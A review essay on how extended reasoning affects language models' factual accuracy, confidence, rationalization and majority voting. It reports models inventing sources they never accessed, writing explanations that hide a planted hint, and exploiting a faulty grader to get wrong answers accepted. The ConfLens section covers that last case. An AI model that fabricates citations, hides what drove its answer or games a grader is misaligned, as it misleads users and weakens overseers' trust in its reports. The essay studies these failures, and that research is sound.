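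At small budgets, a model sometimes declines to answer only because its thinking is cut off. One question was about the size of a bail bond set in Florida in 2006. With a budget of 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking ended before it reached a figure, and it declined to answer. With 512 tokens, it answered $2 million, and the summary of its thinking cited CNN, the *New York Times* and court documents for that figure. The model had no access to any of these sources, and the reference answer was $3,000.

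### Why computation can't supply a missing fact

Zhao and colleagues prove that there is a limit to how much thinking alone can help on questions like these. They consider an "arbitrary fact", which nobody could work out from general patterns, such as a stranger's birthday. The right answer, A, is equally likely to be any of m candidates. The proof uses mutual information, written I(X; Y), which is the number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X.

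1. Training produces a fixed model, M. Whatever the model holds about the right answer amounts to I(A; M) bits.
2. While answering, the model writes a reasoning trace, T. Each token depends on the question, the text so far and the model's weights. The truth has no other route into the trace, so anything T reveals about A was already in M.
3. The final answer, R, depends only on the question and the trace, plus some randomness.

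This makes a chain, A → M → T → R. By the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, no step in such a chain can add information about its starting point:

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M)

T can also stand for a hundred separate traces with a vote at the end, so self-consistency has the same ceiling.

Fano's inequality turns the ceiling into a minimum error rate. With information measured in bits, and with "I don't know" counted as an error:

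P(not right) ≥ 1 − (I(A; M) + 1) / log₂ m

If a question has 1,000 possible answers and the model has one bit of information about which is right, its error rate is at least 1 − 2/log₂ 1,000 = 1 − 2/9.97, or about 80%. More thinking therefore cannot raise its accuracy above about 20%.

The bound is loose. For a model with zero bits of knowledge, it still allows an accuracy of about 10%, although pure guessing would be right only once in a thousand tries. It also weakens quickly as the number of candidates falls. If only 30 years were plausible for Mylopoulos's fellowship, the bound for a model with one bit of knowledge would guarantee only that the error rate is at least 59%.

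The theorem limits accuracy but not confidence. A well-calibrated model with one bit of information about the answer would keep declining to answer however long it thought. If it does answer, most of its answers must be wrong. With 1,000 candidates and one bit, a model can get at most 20% of such questions right, so if it answers 90% of them, it must get at least 70% of all the questions wrong. The theorem therefore explains why the extra answers are mostly wrong, but not why the model gives them. Zhao and colleagues leave that question open, though they mention that training and benchmarks often reward guessing.

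The theorem also doesn't establish how much information a particular model holds, or how much of it the model can produce in a quick answer. In a mathematics problem, the question already determines the answer, so the model lacks only computation and thinking can help a great deal. When a model fails a factual question, it may lack the fact, or it may hold the fact and still fail to produce it.

### Facts the model holds but can't recall

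Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to distinguish facts a model has not stored from facts it has stored but cannot access. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could reproduce it without thinking when given the passage before it. It counted as known only if the model could usually answer four questions about it, two in each direction (for example, where Oasis played their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club).

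GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. In models built for thinking, turning thinking on recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not known, compared with 5–20% of those that weren't stored. The 5–20% figure needn't contradict the theorem, since a model may infer an answer from other facts or have stored a fact that the storage test missed.

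The 95–98% figure probably overstates how much these models know. Wikipedia's facts are fairly prominent, and a passage of about 100 words can make the next detail easier to guess, although the researchers tried to filter out guessable details. A small model is more likely not to have stored a fact such as the year a computer scientist received a fellowship at all.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) turned reasoning on and off in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and checked whether at least one was right. Reasoning raised that chance on both sets of questions, and in some cases nearly doubled it. A model can do better on this measure just by varying its answers. When the answer is a year, for example, a model that guesses enough different years will eventually include the right one. But single-answer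 accuracy rose too, and Calderon and colleagues found that thinking made models more consistently right on the same question, which is hard to explain by variety.

Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original trace. Compared with no reasoning, this filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up subset of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, which uses simple question templates. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the extra tokens must have let the model do useful computation even though the words contained nothing relevant to the question. The model's ordinary traces were only slightly more accurate, at about 27.9% and 56.9%.

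More filler didn't keep helping. On SimpleQA Verified, recall improved up to about 2,048 tokens and then declined steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384.

The content of a trace also matters. The researchers extracted the facts from each trace, removed any statement that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning turned off. These facts helped more than meaningless text of the same length. For example, the model at first gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal, but gave the right one when it was given its own list of the earlier kings.

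Reasoning models may not fully use this ability. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that telling gpt-oss-20b to think step by step raised its factual recall by 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 points on Natural Questions, but didn't help on mathematics. Training the model to recall facts improved its recall further.

These results fit with the flat accuracy that Zhao and colleagues found, because most of the benefit comes early. GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA doubled with fewer than 500 tokens of thinking, then hardly changed with about eight times as many. The model seems to recover most of what it can within a few hundred tokens, and after that, more thinking mainly changes how often it attempts an answer.

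### Adding a search tool

A search tool gives the model a second source of information about the answer, so the ceiling is no longer I(A; M). Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, where the clues are scattered across hard-to-find documents. With search, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens didn't change accuracy and raised wrong answers by over 10 percentage points.

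This is the clearest sign that the model lacked information. As in the forecasting tests, though, a larger budget may also have meant more searching. Search also helped far more than thinking on Lacombe and colleagues' climate labels, but it may simply have found the labels themselves.

### Is it confirmation bias?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that long traces show confirmation bias, the human tendency to look for support for existing beliefs. Part of their evidence is that the wrong answer first appears relatively earlier in gpt-oss-20b's traces at high effort than at low effort. On SimpleQA, it appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. On FRAMES, the figures were 68.2% and 26.3%.

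The paper describes the wrong answer as appearing earlier in longer traces, but it measures position as a fraction of the trace, which shrinks as the trace grows even if the absolute position stays the same. The model's SimpleQA traces grew more than eightfold. If a short trace has 200 tokens and a long one 1,600, the wrong answer first appears later in the long trace, after about 275 tokens rather than about 91. The low-effort and high-effort groups also contain different questions, because many of the wrong answers at high effort were to questions the model had declined at low effort. The wrong answer also recurs more often in long traces, but they have more room for any kind of repetition.

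The positions show that the model writes most of a long trace after first mentioning its eventual wrong answer. Judging whether it uses that space to test the answer or to support it requires looking at the content, and the evidence about content is limited to a few example traces.

In one of these cases, the question asked for the central antagonist of a game that the developer of *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* had released ten years before it. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b dated *Wonderlands* to 2024, couldn't settle on the earlier game, and declined to answer. At high effort, it made the same mistake about the date, chose a game from 2014, and invented a plot about an alien ship called the Ark, which it attributed to Wikipedia. Late in the trace, it considered *Borderlands 2*, from 2012, and a release date of 2022 for *Wonderlands*, which would have led to the right answer, Handsome Jack. It then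 wrote that 2022 "is not 10 years prior" and went back to the Ark. This looks like confirmation bias. The model had the facts it needed, so the failure wasn't only due to missing knowledge.

In a larger-scale test, Gekhman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash was less likely to reach the right answer when its trace contained a false fact. They used a model with web search to check the facts in 100 traces per question. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the traces with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. The gap was much larger on EntityQuestions, at 71.1% against 32.2%.

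Hard questions could cause both the false facts and the wrong answers, so the researchers also compared traces for the same question. For each question, they plotted accuracy in traces with false facts against accuracy in traces without them, then fitted lines with slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. They take a slope below 1 to mean that false facts do harm, but this is weak evidence. Some of the accuracy figures rest on as few as ten traces, and the noise from such small samples flattens a fitted line even when there is no effect. A simulation that selected traces for each question is more convincing. Choosing traces that recalled facts raised accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 30.2%, and requiring those facts to be correct raised it to 31.3%.

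So false details seem to accompany wrong answers even when comparing answers to the same question, but the difference is small. Neither study measured whether inventing a detail makes the model more confident. To find out, researchers would have to insert such details into a trace, or remove them, and see whether the model becomes more or less willing to answer.

### Models released in 2026

Results for newer models are mixed, and few of the tests use several thinking levels on purely factual questions. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that reasoning models made things up more often than models without reasoning, but that a larger thinking budget didn't make this worse. In its tests, gpt-oss-20b, the model with the 25-point rise, made things up less often at medium effort than at low, a change in the opposite direction from the one Zhao and colleagues found. However, the model's traces often ran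 past the token limit at medium and high effort, so missing answers may have affected the comparison.

In *HalluHard* (2026), the thinking version of GPT-5.2 declined significantly more often than the ordinary version, especially on obscure facts, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found that higher effort made the GPT-5.4 models less likely to decline robot instructions they should have questioned, such as ones that referred to a missing object. This shows a similar willingness to go ahead, but the task didn't involve recalling facts.

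*HalluWorld* (2026) tested models in an artificial grid world. GPT-5.5's rate of false statements stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% as reasoning increased from none to high effort, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose only from 7.2% to 8.1% at maximum effort. On questions about causes, though, Claude's rate rose from 19.7% to 27.1%.

The best figures for the strongest models come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. Its *AA-Omniscience* benchmark has 6,000 factual questions and a net score from −100 to 100, which rises with right answers, falls with wrong ones and doesn't change when a model declines to answer. GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at high effort and 43 at the next level up. On the revised question set, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right at maximum effort and 67% one level below. Accuracy therefore still levels off, at least near the top of the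 effort range, but these figures don't show whether the models guess more at high effort than at low.

The same tests show large differences between models at the same effort setting. Artificial Analysis (2026) defines its hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't right, so it measures how often a model answers when it should have declined. At maximum effort, the rate was 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, whose accuracy was also 4 points higher. But Anthropic reports that its newer model, Mythos 5.1, declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones, with a slightly lower net score.

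## When does reasoning defend an answer already chosen?

Reasoning defends an answer already chosen when the answer came from another source, such as a hint or a first guess, and the model would have given it regardless of the reasoning it wrote. This rationalization is hard to spot because more faithful reasoning can look almost the same on the page.

Suppose a model names option C a fifth of the way through its trace, writes "Wait, let me check", goes over the problem again and answers C. It may have solved the problem in the first few lines and then checked its work, or it may have picked C because the user hinted at it and then written reasoning to support it. When a trace appears to move from B to C, the model may have favoured B until it found a mistake, or it may never have been likely to choose B.

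To tell these cases apart, experimenters have to change something and see whether the answer changes. If the hint had pointed to B, a rationalizing model would have argued for B, while a model that had solved the problem would still have answered C.

Later work followed the pattern of two experiments from 2023. Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning traces short and made the model answer from what was left. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the rest of the trace to reach it, but it may have either solved the problem early or been rationalizing. Turpin and colleagues planted hints, for example by arranging the sample questions in a prompt so that the right option was always A. Models often switched to the hinted answer and wrote explanations that didn't mention the hint. This kind of test can catch rationalization, but only when the experimenters have guessed what might be influencing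 the answer.

### How five supporting points turn 60% into 92%

Rationalization can make a model too certain if the model treats its own arguments as evidence. Suppose it favours an answer with 60% confidence, and answers like this are right 60% of the time. It then writes five points in support and treats each as independent evidence that is 1.5 times as likely to turn up if the answer is right as if it is wrong. That factor is called a likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule multiplies it into the odds:

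odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds start at 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. After five points they are 1.5 × 1.5⁵ = 11.4, which is a probability of 92%.

The mistake is in the ratio of 1.5. The model wrote the points because it already favoured the answer, so the correct ratio compares how likely it was to write them in each case:

likelihood ratio = P(model writes this point | answer right) / P(model writes this point | answer wrong)

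If the model would have found five supporting points for whichever answer it favoured, the ratio is 1 and its confidence should stay at 60%. The invented line from John Mylopoulos's CV is an example, since the model could have invented one for any year. Some points may be real facts that the model had not yet taken into account, and their ratio should be above 1. If each of the five points had a ratio of 1.1, the model's confidence should rise to 71%.

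A real check is different because the answer can fail it. Suppose a check catches half of all wrong answers and never rejects a right one. An answer that starts with a 60% probability of being right has an 80% chance of passing. Its probability rises to 75% if it passes and drops to zero if it fails. The average is still 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 0% = 60%, because the possible fall offsets the possible rise. Passing five such independent checks would justify 98% confidence, which is more than the five supporting points produced. But repeating a check that overlooks the same mistake every time adds nothing after the first pass.

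A model can make a real check of its answer without outside information, for example by redoing a calculation in a mathematics problem using a different method.

The five-point calculation is an illustration, and nobody has shown that language models add up their arguments this way. Some evidence suggests that people do something similar. In 1980, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people answer general-knowledge questions and list reasons before stating their confidence. Listing reasons against the chosen answer brought confidence closer to accuracy, while listing reasons in favour made little difference, presumably because people had already thought of those. Tesser argued in 1978 that thinking about something tends to make people's attitudes towards it more extreme, even when they learn nothing new. That work is a looser parallel, because attitudes aren't right or wrong.

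The finding in people about reasons against an answer resembles a result from Yoon and colleagues, whose model became more overconfident when they removed the alternatives from its trace. But the cause may be different in language models, so the analogy can't replace tests on them.

### A model in which the first guess never changes

Hiremath and Hiremath turn this idea into a formal model, which they call hypothesis lock-in. It has three steps:

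1. The model draws a first guess, h₀, from the probabilities it gives the possible answers.
2. It writes each token of its trace given h₀ and the text so far. Text that supports h₀ becomes more and more likely.
3. It states a confidence that rises with the share of the trace that supports h₀.

Whether the final answer is right depends only on h₀, so accuracy stays fixed while confidence grows. In the five-point example, confidence would rise to 92% while accuracy stayed at 60%, an overconfidence gap of 32 points.

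Most of this conclusion is built into the assumptions. If a model never revises its first guess, longer reasoning can't improve its accuracy, and if confidence depends on how one-sided the trace is, a more one-sided trace will raise it. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models can revise their answers partway through, so how well the conclusion applies to them depends on how often they do.

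Their experiment with Llama-3.1-8B should have helped to answer this. They set the amount of reasoning by instruction, from "answer directly" to exploring several approaches and checking the work. Adding the reported accuracy to the reported overconfidence gap gives the average confidence at each level:

| Reasoning | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap | Implied average confidence | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
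| None | 46.1% | 0.493 | 95.4% | 0.044 |
| Light | 73.2% | 0.249 | 98.1% | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 0.336 | 98.9% | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 0.245 | 98.4% | 0.015 |

ECE is never smaller than the overconfidence gap, so the last column can't describe the same answers as the rest of the table. The contradiction appears at every level and in the one result for the larger Llama-3.3-70B, where ECE is 0.035 and the gap is 0.155. Averaging over the experiment's three runs can't explain it, because the same limit applies within each run.

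If the accuracy figures are sound, they count against lock-in. Under lock-in, accuracy should have stayed near 46%, but it rose by almost 28 points, while confidence rose by only 3 points because it was already close to the maximum. The gap between confidence and accuracy halved when it should have grown. Hiremath and Hiremath point to a syllogism that the model got wrong with full confidence both without reasoning and with light reasoning. Lock-in would explain that mistake, but so would an inability to do syllogisms. Only 42% of the responses were usable, so the rise in accuracy could partly reflect which questions the model gave usable responses to at each reasoning level.

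### Where the answer settles

Tracking a model's answer through its reasoning trace is a better way to find out how long first guesses last. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) does this for gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions.

They cut each trace after every sentence, closed the reasoning and added a phrase that made the model answer immediately. They used the probability of the most likely first token of that answer as the model's confidence, pᵢ, after sentence i. The commitment point is the sentence with the largest increase in confidence, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

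For gpt-oss-20b, confidence usually jumped once. Across 3,119 traces, the largest increase was a median of 4.6 times the next largest (95% interval 4.3 to 4.9). The jump came between 43% and 68% of the way through the trace, depending on the dataset. Gemma often reached its final answer after 13% to 23% of its tokens. Confidence stayed high after the jump in all three models.

Text after the commitment point, where the model jumps to its final answer, could be a real check rather than a justification for a choice already made. Scalena and colleagues call this text "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has no effect on the answer, but a check that confirms the answer also leaves it unchanged. If a check had found a mistake and the model had changed its answer, the commitment point would normally have come later, and the check would have counted as reasoning before it. Text after the commitment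 point will therefore look ineffective whether or not it could have changed the answer.

The way they selected traces also removes most of the likely cases of rationalization. They dropped a trace if the model was already right without reasoning, or if reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. The second rule excludes traces in which the model guesses wrongly at the start and defends that guess to the end. In most of the remaining traces, reasoning took the model from a wrong answer to a right one.

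In these traces, the text before the commitment point clearly affects the model's answer. Scalena and colleagues changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's working on AIME problems by up to 5. When they kept only the text up to the commitment point and changed 20% of its numbers, the model still gave its original answer in 61% of runs. When they kept the whole trace and changed 20% of the numbers after that point, the model gave its original answer in 95% of runs.

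When half the later numbers were changed, however, the answer stayed the same in only 72% of runs. This is evidence against the claim that later text has little or no influence. The original text after the commitment point agreed with the answer and so didn't change it, but text that disagreed sometimes did. One would expect a working check to behave this way, although some of the altered numbers may have been restatements of the answer.

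Many traces also contain real revisions. In about 41% of gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, the model gave at least one intermediate answer with fairly high confidence when interrupted, then later dropped it. These traces were more than twice as long as the others (688 tokens against 306). The way the traces were selected makes revision look more common than it is, but the results don't fit the claim that the first guess almost never changes.

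Someone reading the trace would struggle to find the commitment point. Sentences that open with words such as "wait", "but" and "check" were about as common after it as before it, with no consistent difference across the three models. The jump in the answer's probability may often come when the model first writes the answer, since having it in the text makes it more probable. In that case the commitment point shows when the model reached its answer, but not whether it had good grounds for it.

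### Early confidence as a sign of a shortcut

Early commitment is more suspicious when the model couldn't have solved the problem by then. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested this in *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) by giving models of 3 to 4 billion parameters ways to get answers accepted without solving the problems. They call their detection method ConfLens.

The experimenters used three kinds of shortcut. In the most obvious one, the prompt included the correct answer and attributed it to a Stanford professor. In the second, the correct answer appeared without comment, for example as the number of a mathematics question, and the experimenters used reinforcement learning to train the model until it exploited the pattern. In the third, they trained the model with a faulty grader that also accepted any mathematics answer divisible by 5 or any programming answer that contained a 2.

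A trace counted as a shortcut if its answer was right with the hint and wrong without it. In the faulty-grader case, the answer had to pass the faulty check and fail the proper one. These labels come from changing the prompt or the grader, so they don't depend on anyone's impression of the trace.

ConfLens makes the model answer after each reasoning step and uses entropy to measure how concentrated its probabilities are on a few possible next tokens. It then computes the area under the confidence curve for the whole trace. This area is larger when the model is confident from the start than when it becomes confident only near the end. The table gives the range of AUROC across three models for separating shortcut traces from ordinary ones.

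| | Answer attributed to a professor | Answer placed in the prompt without comment | Faulty grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.784–0.827 | 0.858–0.944 | 0.904–0.952 |
| Programming | 0.637–0.710 | 0.688–0.774 | 0.702–0.773 |

Early confidence is therefore a strong sign of a shortcut in mathematics and a modest one in programming, where Zhang and colleagues think longer answers make confidence harder to measure. ConfLens also detected shortcuts in mathematics better than GPT-4o did by reading the traces. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed shortcuts and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.73 and 0.95, compared with 0.59 to 0.66 for GPT-4o.

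Differences in difficulty probably don't explain the result. Shortcut traces come from questions that the model fails without help, so those questions should be harder than the others, and a model would normally be less confident early on a hard question. But when the answer is in the prompt, it's unsurprising that the model gives it a high probability from the beginning. The faulty grader is more interesting because the prompt contained no answer to copy. Even there, a model that has learned to produce multiples of 5 may be easy to recognize, and a shortcut that nobody planted could be much harder to detect.

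ConfLens also doesn't distinguish shortcuts from easy questions. A model that solves 7 × 8 in its first line will be confident from then on, so it will get the same large area as a model that copied the answer. A high score is a reason to look for a hint or a flaw in the grader, but it doesn't prove that either exists.

The models' stated confidence, however, tended to be lower on shortcut traces than on ordinary ones in 8 of 12 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues measured it in two ways, by asking for a number and by asking whether the answer would pass the grader. They suggest the models were deliberately understating their confidence. A simpler explanation is that the questions were harder and the working didn't support the answer. In either case, a model can rationalize an answer without claiming to be especially sure of it, so the jump from 60% to 92% in the five-point example isn't inevitable.

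### Changing the reasoning halfway through

Researchers can also test whether a model merely follows its earlier text by putting a mistake into that text. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata did this with nine open reasoning models. They stopped each trace at one of five points, made a change, and had the model continue eight times. Some changes were harmful, such as a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact. Others were irrelevant, such as a Wikipedia paragraph, or meant to be harmless, such as a paraphrase of the reasoning so far.

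The models usually recovered. In most conditions, at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer on nearly every problem. Recovery was worst in the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) and after early changes. On repeated tests with up to five wrong steps in a row, the two strongest models still got more than 99% right.

In the printed examples, the models often started to recover by questioning the inserted text. After an invented fact about multiplying by 9, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem. About 15% of sentences normally expressed doubt, but the share rose sharply after a change and returned to normal within about five sentences.

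The harmless paraphrase caused the most consistent drop in accuracy. It removed many expressions of doubt, and the models then continued in the same assured style, expressing doubt in only 7.6% of sentences. Traces became about 60% shorter in three models but more than tripled in length in two others. Yoon and colleagues had found that removing hedges made a model overconfident, and here the loss of doubt also seems to have made models less likely to correct themselves. The paraphrase may have changed other things too, although von Recum and colleagues compared 100 paraphrases with the originals to check that the meaning was the same.

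Adding the word "Wait" after a change to the reasoning tests doubt more directly. On logic problems, it improved recovery by up to 20.5 percentage points when the change inserted text about an unrelated topic, but by less than 1 point when the change was a wrong step. Recovery had little room to improve after a wrong step, so this result is weak evidence about how well doubt works against real mistakes.

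The experiment is good evidence that these models can recover from a mistake in earlier text. It's weaker evidence about rationalization, because every trace came from a problem that all the models had solved, and the mistake came from another model. A model can probably reject another model's error and return to a correct solution more easily than it can give up its own wrong answer, especially if it has no better answer to return to.

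Making a model recheck its own finished work comes closer to that situation. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev had models solve 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems presented after a long, irrelevant extract from Shakespeare. They then added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the traces and let the models continue. With the extract still in place, the recheck raised Gemma 4 31B's accuracy from 67.0% to 68.3% and Qwen3.5-27B's from 67.8% to 68.5%, a net gain of only three to five problems per model, which could be chance. When they removed the extract before the recheck, the same traces led to 71.8% for Gemma and 69.3% for Qwen. Gemma, at least, seems able to correct some of its finished answers.

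Irrelevant text had an even larger effect on stated confidence. Rodionov and colleagues showed Qwen3-32B the same almost finished reasoning traces with different text in front of them and asked how confident it was. The model gave its highest confidence score to 41.2% of the traces with nothing in front of them, and to 85.4% when about 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text came first. Because the arguments in the traces were identical, the model's confidence can't have depended only on how many supporting points it had written.

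The irrelevant text also made the model less likely to keep checking its answer. When the experimenters removed the last 64 tokens of a trace and let the model write them again, it ended its reasoning 21% of the time without the irrelevant text and 46% of the time with it.

### Do models resist evidence against their answers?

Zhao and colleagues suspected confirmation bias in long traces. If models have this bias, the answer they first lean toward should affect both the reasoning they write and how they use it. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) looked for this in three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, measuring each model's leaning by the probabilities it gave the options before any reasoning.

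When Mistral-7B started out strongly favouring one option, its reasoning was shorter, gave fewer grounds for rejecting the others, and was more likely to end in that option. This held for wrong answers too, so reasoning helped least when the model was confidently wrong. The pattern fits confirmation bias, but it could also have other causes. An easy question would also produce a strong initial preference, short reasoning and an unchanged answer, and a model with a firm misconception would repeat it even if it weighed evidence without bias.

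To get around this, Wan and colleagues had one model read another model's reasoning for an answer different from the first model's own. They used only reasoning that they judged sufficient to reach its answer. The table shows how often the first model adopted that answer.

| Reader and dataset | Strong leaning | Medium leaning | Weak leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B, CommonsenseQA | 50.0% | 63.6% | 77.6% |
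| Mistral-7B, CommonsenseQA | 51.0% | 71.8% | 83.3% |
| OLMo2-7B, SocialIQA | 41.7% | 42.5% | 56.5% |
| Mistral-7B, SocialIQA | 38.0% | 56.7% | 69.8% |

The reader's first leaning clearly affects how it responds to an argument it didn't write. But resisting an argument isn't always a mistake, because a reader with a strong leaning may well have been right, and the comparison doesn't separate good arguments from bad ones. A well-calibrated reader would also need more persuading to give up a belief it held with 95% confidence than one it held with 55%.

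Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, avoided this problem by using puzzles in which the rules settle when a belief should change. A familiar version would be that birds normally fly, so Pingu flies, until one learns that Pingu is a penguin. Their puzzles used made-up words, so that models couldn't rely on what they knew about real animals. After each new fact, the model had to say whether a conclusion still followed. The measure of bias compares cases in which the model had just answered "yes":

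bias gap = accuracy when the new fact supports "yes" − accuracy when it defeats "yes"

On puzzles about default rules such as the one about birds, GPT-5.1 had a gap of 0.935. When a new fact defeated its conclusion, it answered correctly 3.5% of the time. Qwen3-32B's gap was 0.670 with thinking off and 0.008 with it on. The Qwen3-32B comparison uses the same model and puzzles, so it's good evidence that thinking can help a model give up an answer instead of defending it.

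But GPT-5 mini, also a reasoning model, had a gap of 0.668. It recognized 95.4% of the time that the new fact weakened the conclusion, but gave the correct new answer only 20.3% of the time. Its gap was just 0.003 on puzzles about properties passed down through categories, so it isn't generally unable to revise its answers.

A model can also have a large bias gap without being biased in how it weighs evidence. If it tends to repeat an earlier "yes", it will be right when a new fact supports the conclusion and wrong when the fact defeats it, so it would show a large gap even if it ignored both kinds of evidence equally. The gap also depended on question order. One Gemma 4 model had almost no gap when Sadhu and colleagues first asked whether the conclusion still followed and then how the new fact affected it, but a gap of 0.259 when they reversed the questions.

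These puzzles also provide the contrary evidence, which a model reasoning alone has to find for itself. Qwen3-32B's success with thinking turned on shows that it can use an objection it is given, but not that it would have thought of the objection itself. gpt-oss-20b needed to think of its own objection before settling on 2005 for John Mylopoulos.

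## Does agreement among many samples show that an answer is right?

Agreement among a model's samples is some evidence that an answer is right, but the strength of that evidence varies a lot between models and kinds of question. A large majority shows which answer the model is most likely to give, and more samples only make that clearer. On hard science questions, OpenAI's gpt-4.1 often gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples, and almost half of those answers were wrong.

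The practice of counting samples comes mainly from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang et al., 2023), first posted in 2022. At the time, a model usually wrote a single reasoning trace, choosing the most likely token at each step. Wang et al. instead sampled many traces and took the most common final answer, a method they called self-consistency. They reasoned that a hard problem usually has several routes to its one right answer. If mistakes lead to many different answers, a vote will filter them out. The method raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on the school math problems in GSM8K and by 3.9 on the science questions in ARC-Challenge.

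Voting has kept working on later models. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2025) compared a single response with a vote over ten responses on six short-answer benchmarks. Voting did better on all six for all three models, by an average of 7.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 3.1 for Qwen3-8B and 1.3 for Llama 3.3 70B.

These results show that the most common answer is right more often than a single sample, but not how much to trust a particular answer when many samples agree on it.

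### How 101 votes can mislead

Suppose a model answers the question about John Mylopoulos many times. It gives 2005 in 60% of its samples and 1993, the right year, in the other 40%. A single sample is wrong 60% of the time, the majority of 11 samples is wrong 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 samples is wrong about 98% of the time:

P(wrong majority) = Σₖ₌₅₁¹⁰¹ C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.98

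The agreement rate stays near 60% however many samples the model writes. A user who takes that rate as the model's confidence will be 60% sure of a wrong answer, which isn't a terrible mistake. The damage comes from counting every vote as separate evidence about the truth. Suppose the votes split 61 to 40, and the user assumes that each one is 1.5 times as likely to go to 2005 if 2005 is right as if it is wrong. A vote for 1993 cancels a vote for 2005, which leaves 2005 ahead by 21:

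odds = 1.5²¹ ≈ 5,000

That is a probability of 99.98% for the wrong year.

The samples are independent in the way that tosses of a biased coin are. Taking more of them gives a better estimate of how often the model gives each answer, but doesn't show which answer is right. After 101 samples, the user knows that the model answers 2005 about 60% of the time. If answers that the model gives about that often have been right 65% of the time on similar questions, the user should be 65% confident in 2005, and should still be 65% confident after 1,000 samples.

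The usual argument for trusting majorities is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which says that if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority of a large enough group is almost always right. For a language model, samples have to be right more than half the time on each question, not just on average. For example, a model might be right 80% of the time on half its questions and 40% of the time on the other half, where all its wrong samples give the same answer. A single sample is then right 60% of the time overall. A vote over five samples is right 63% of the time, but a vote over 101 is right only 51% of the time, because it gets nearly all the easier questions right and nearly all the harder ones wrong.

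Voting works much better when the wrong answers differ from one another. If the correct year, 1993, gets 40% of the samples and ten other years get 6% each, 1993 will win almost every time. The value of a vote therefore depends on both how often the model is wrong and how often its wrong answers match.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* compared how often a model's mistakes coincide when reasoning is on and when it is off. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B have a thinking mode that users can disable, so the versions with and without reasoning share the same weights. These four versions and four other models each answered 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times, for a total of 74,944 samples.

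For each problem, the study computed the chance that two of a model's wrong answers were the same:

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong samples and nₐ is the number that gave the wrong answer a. If six samples are wrong, and four of them answer 12, one answers 15 and one answers 20, then C is 12/30, or 0.4. Each cell in the table gives the average with reasoning off, then on. AMC, like AIME, is an American mathematics competition.

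| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 / 0.509 | 0.297 / 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 / 0.263 | 0.096 / 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 / 0.253 | 0.163 / 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.650 / 0.771 | 0.609 / 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 / 0.748 | 0.590 / 0.771 |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning on. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, this would happen about one time in a thousand. The comparisons aren't fully independent, since they come from only two sets of weights.

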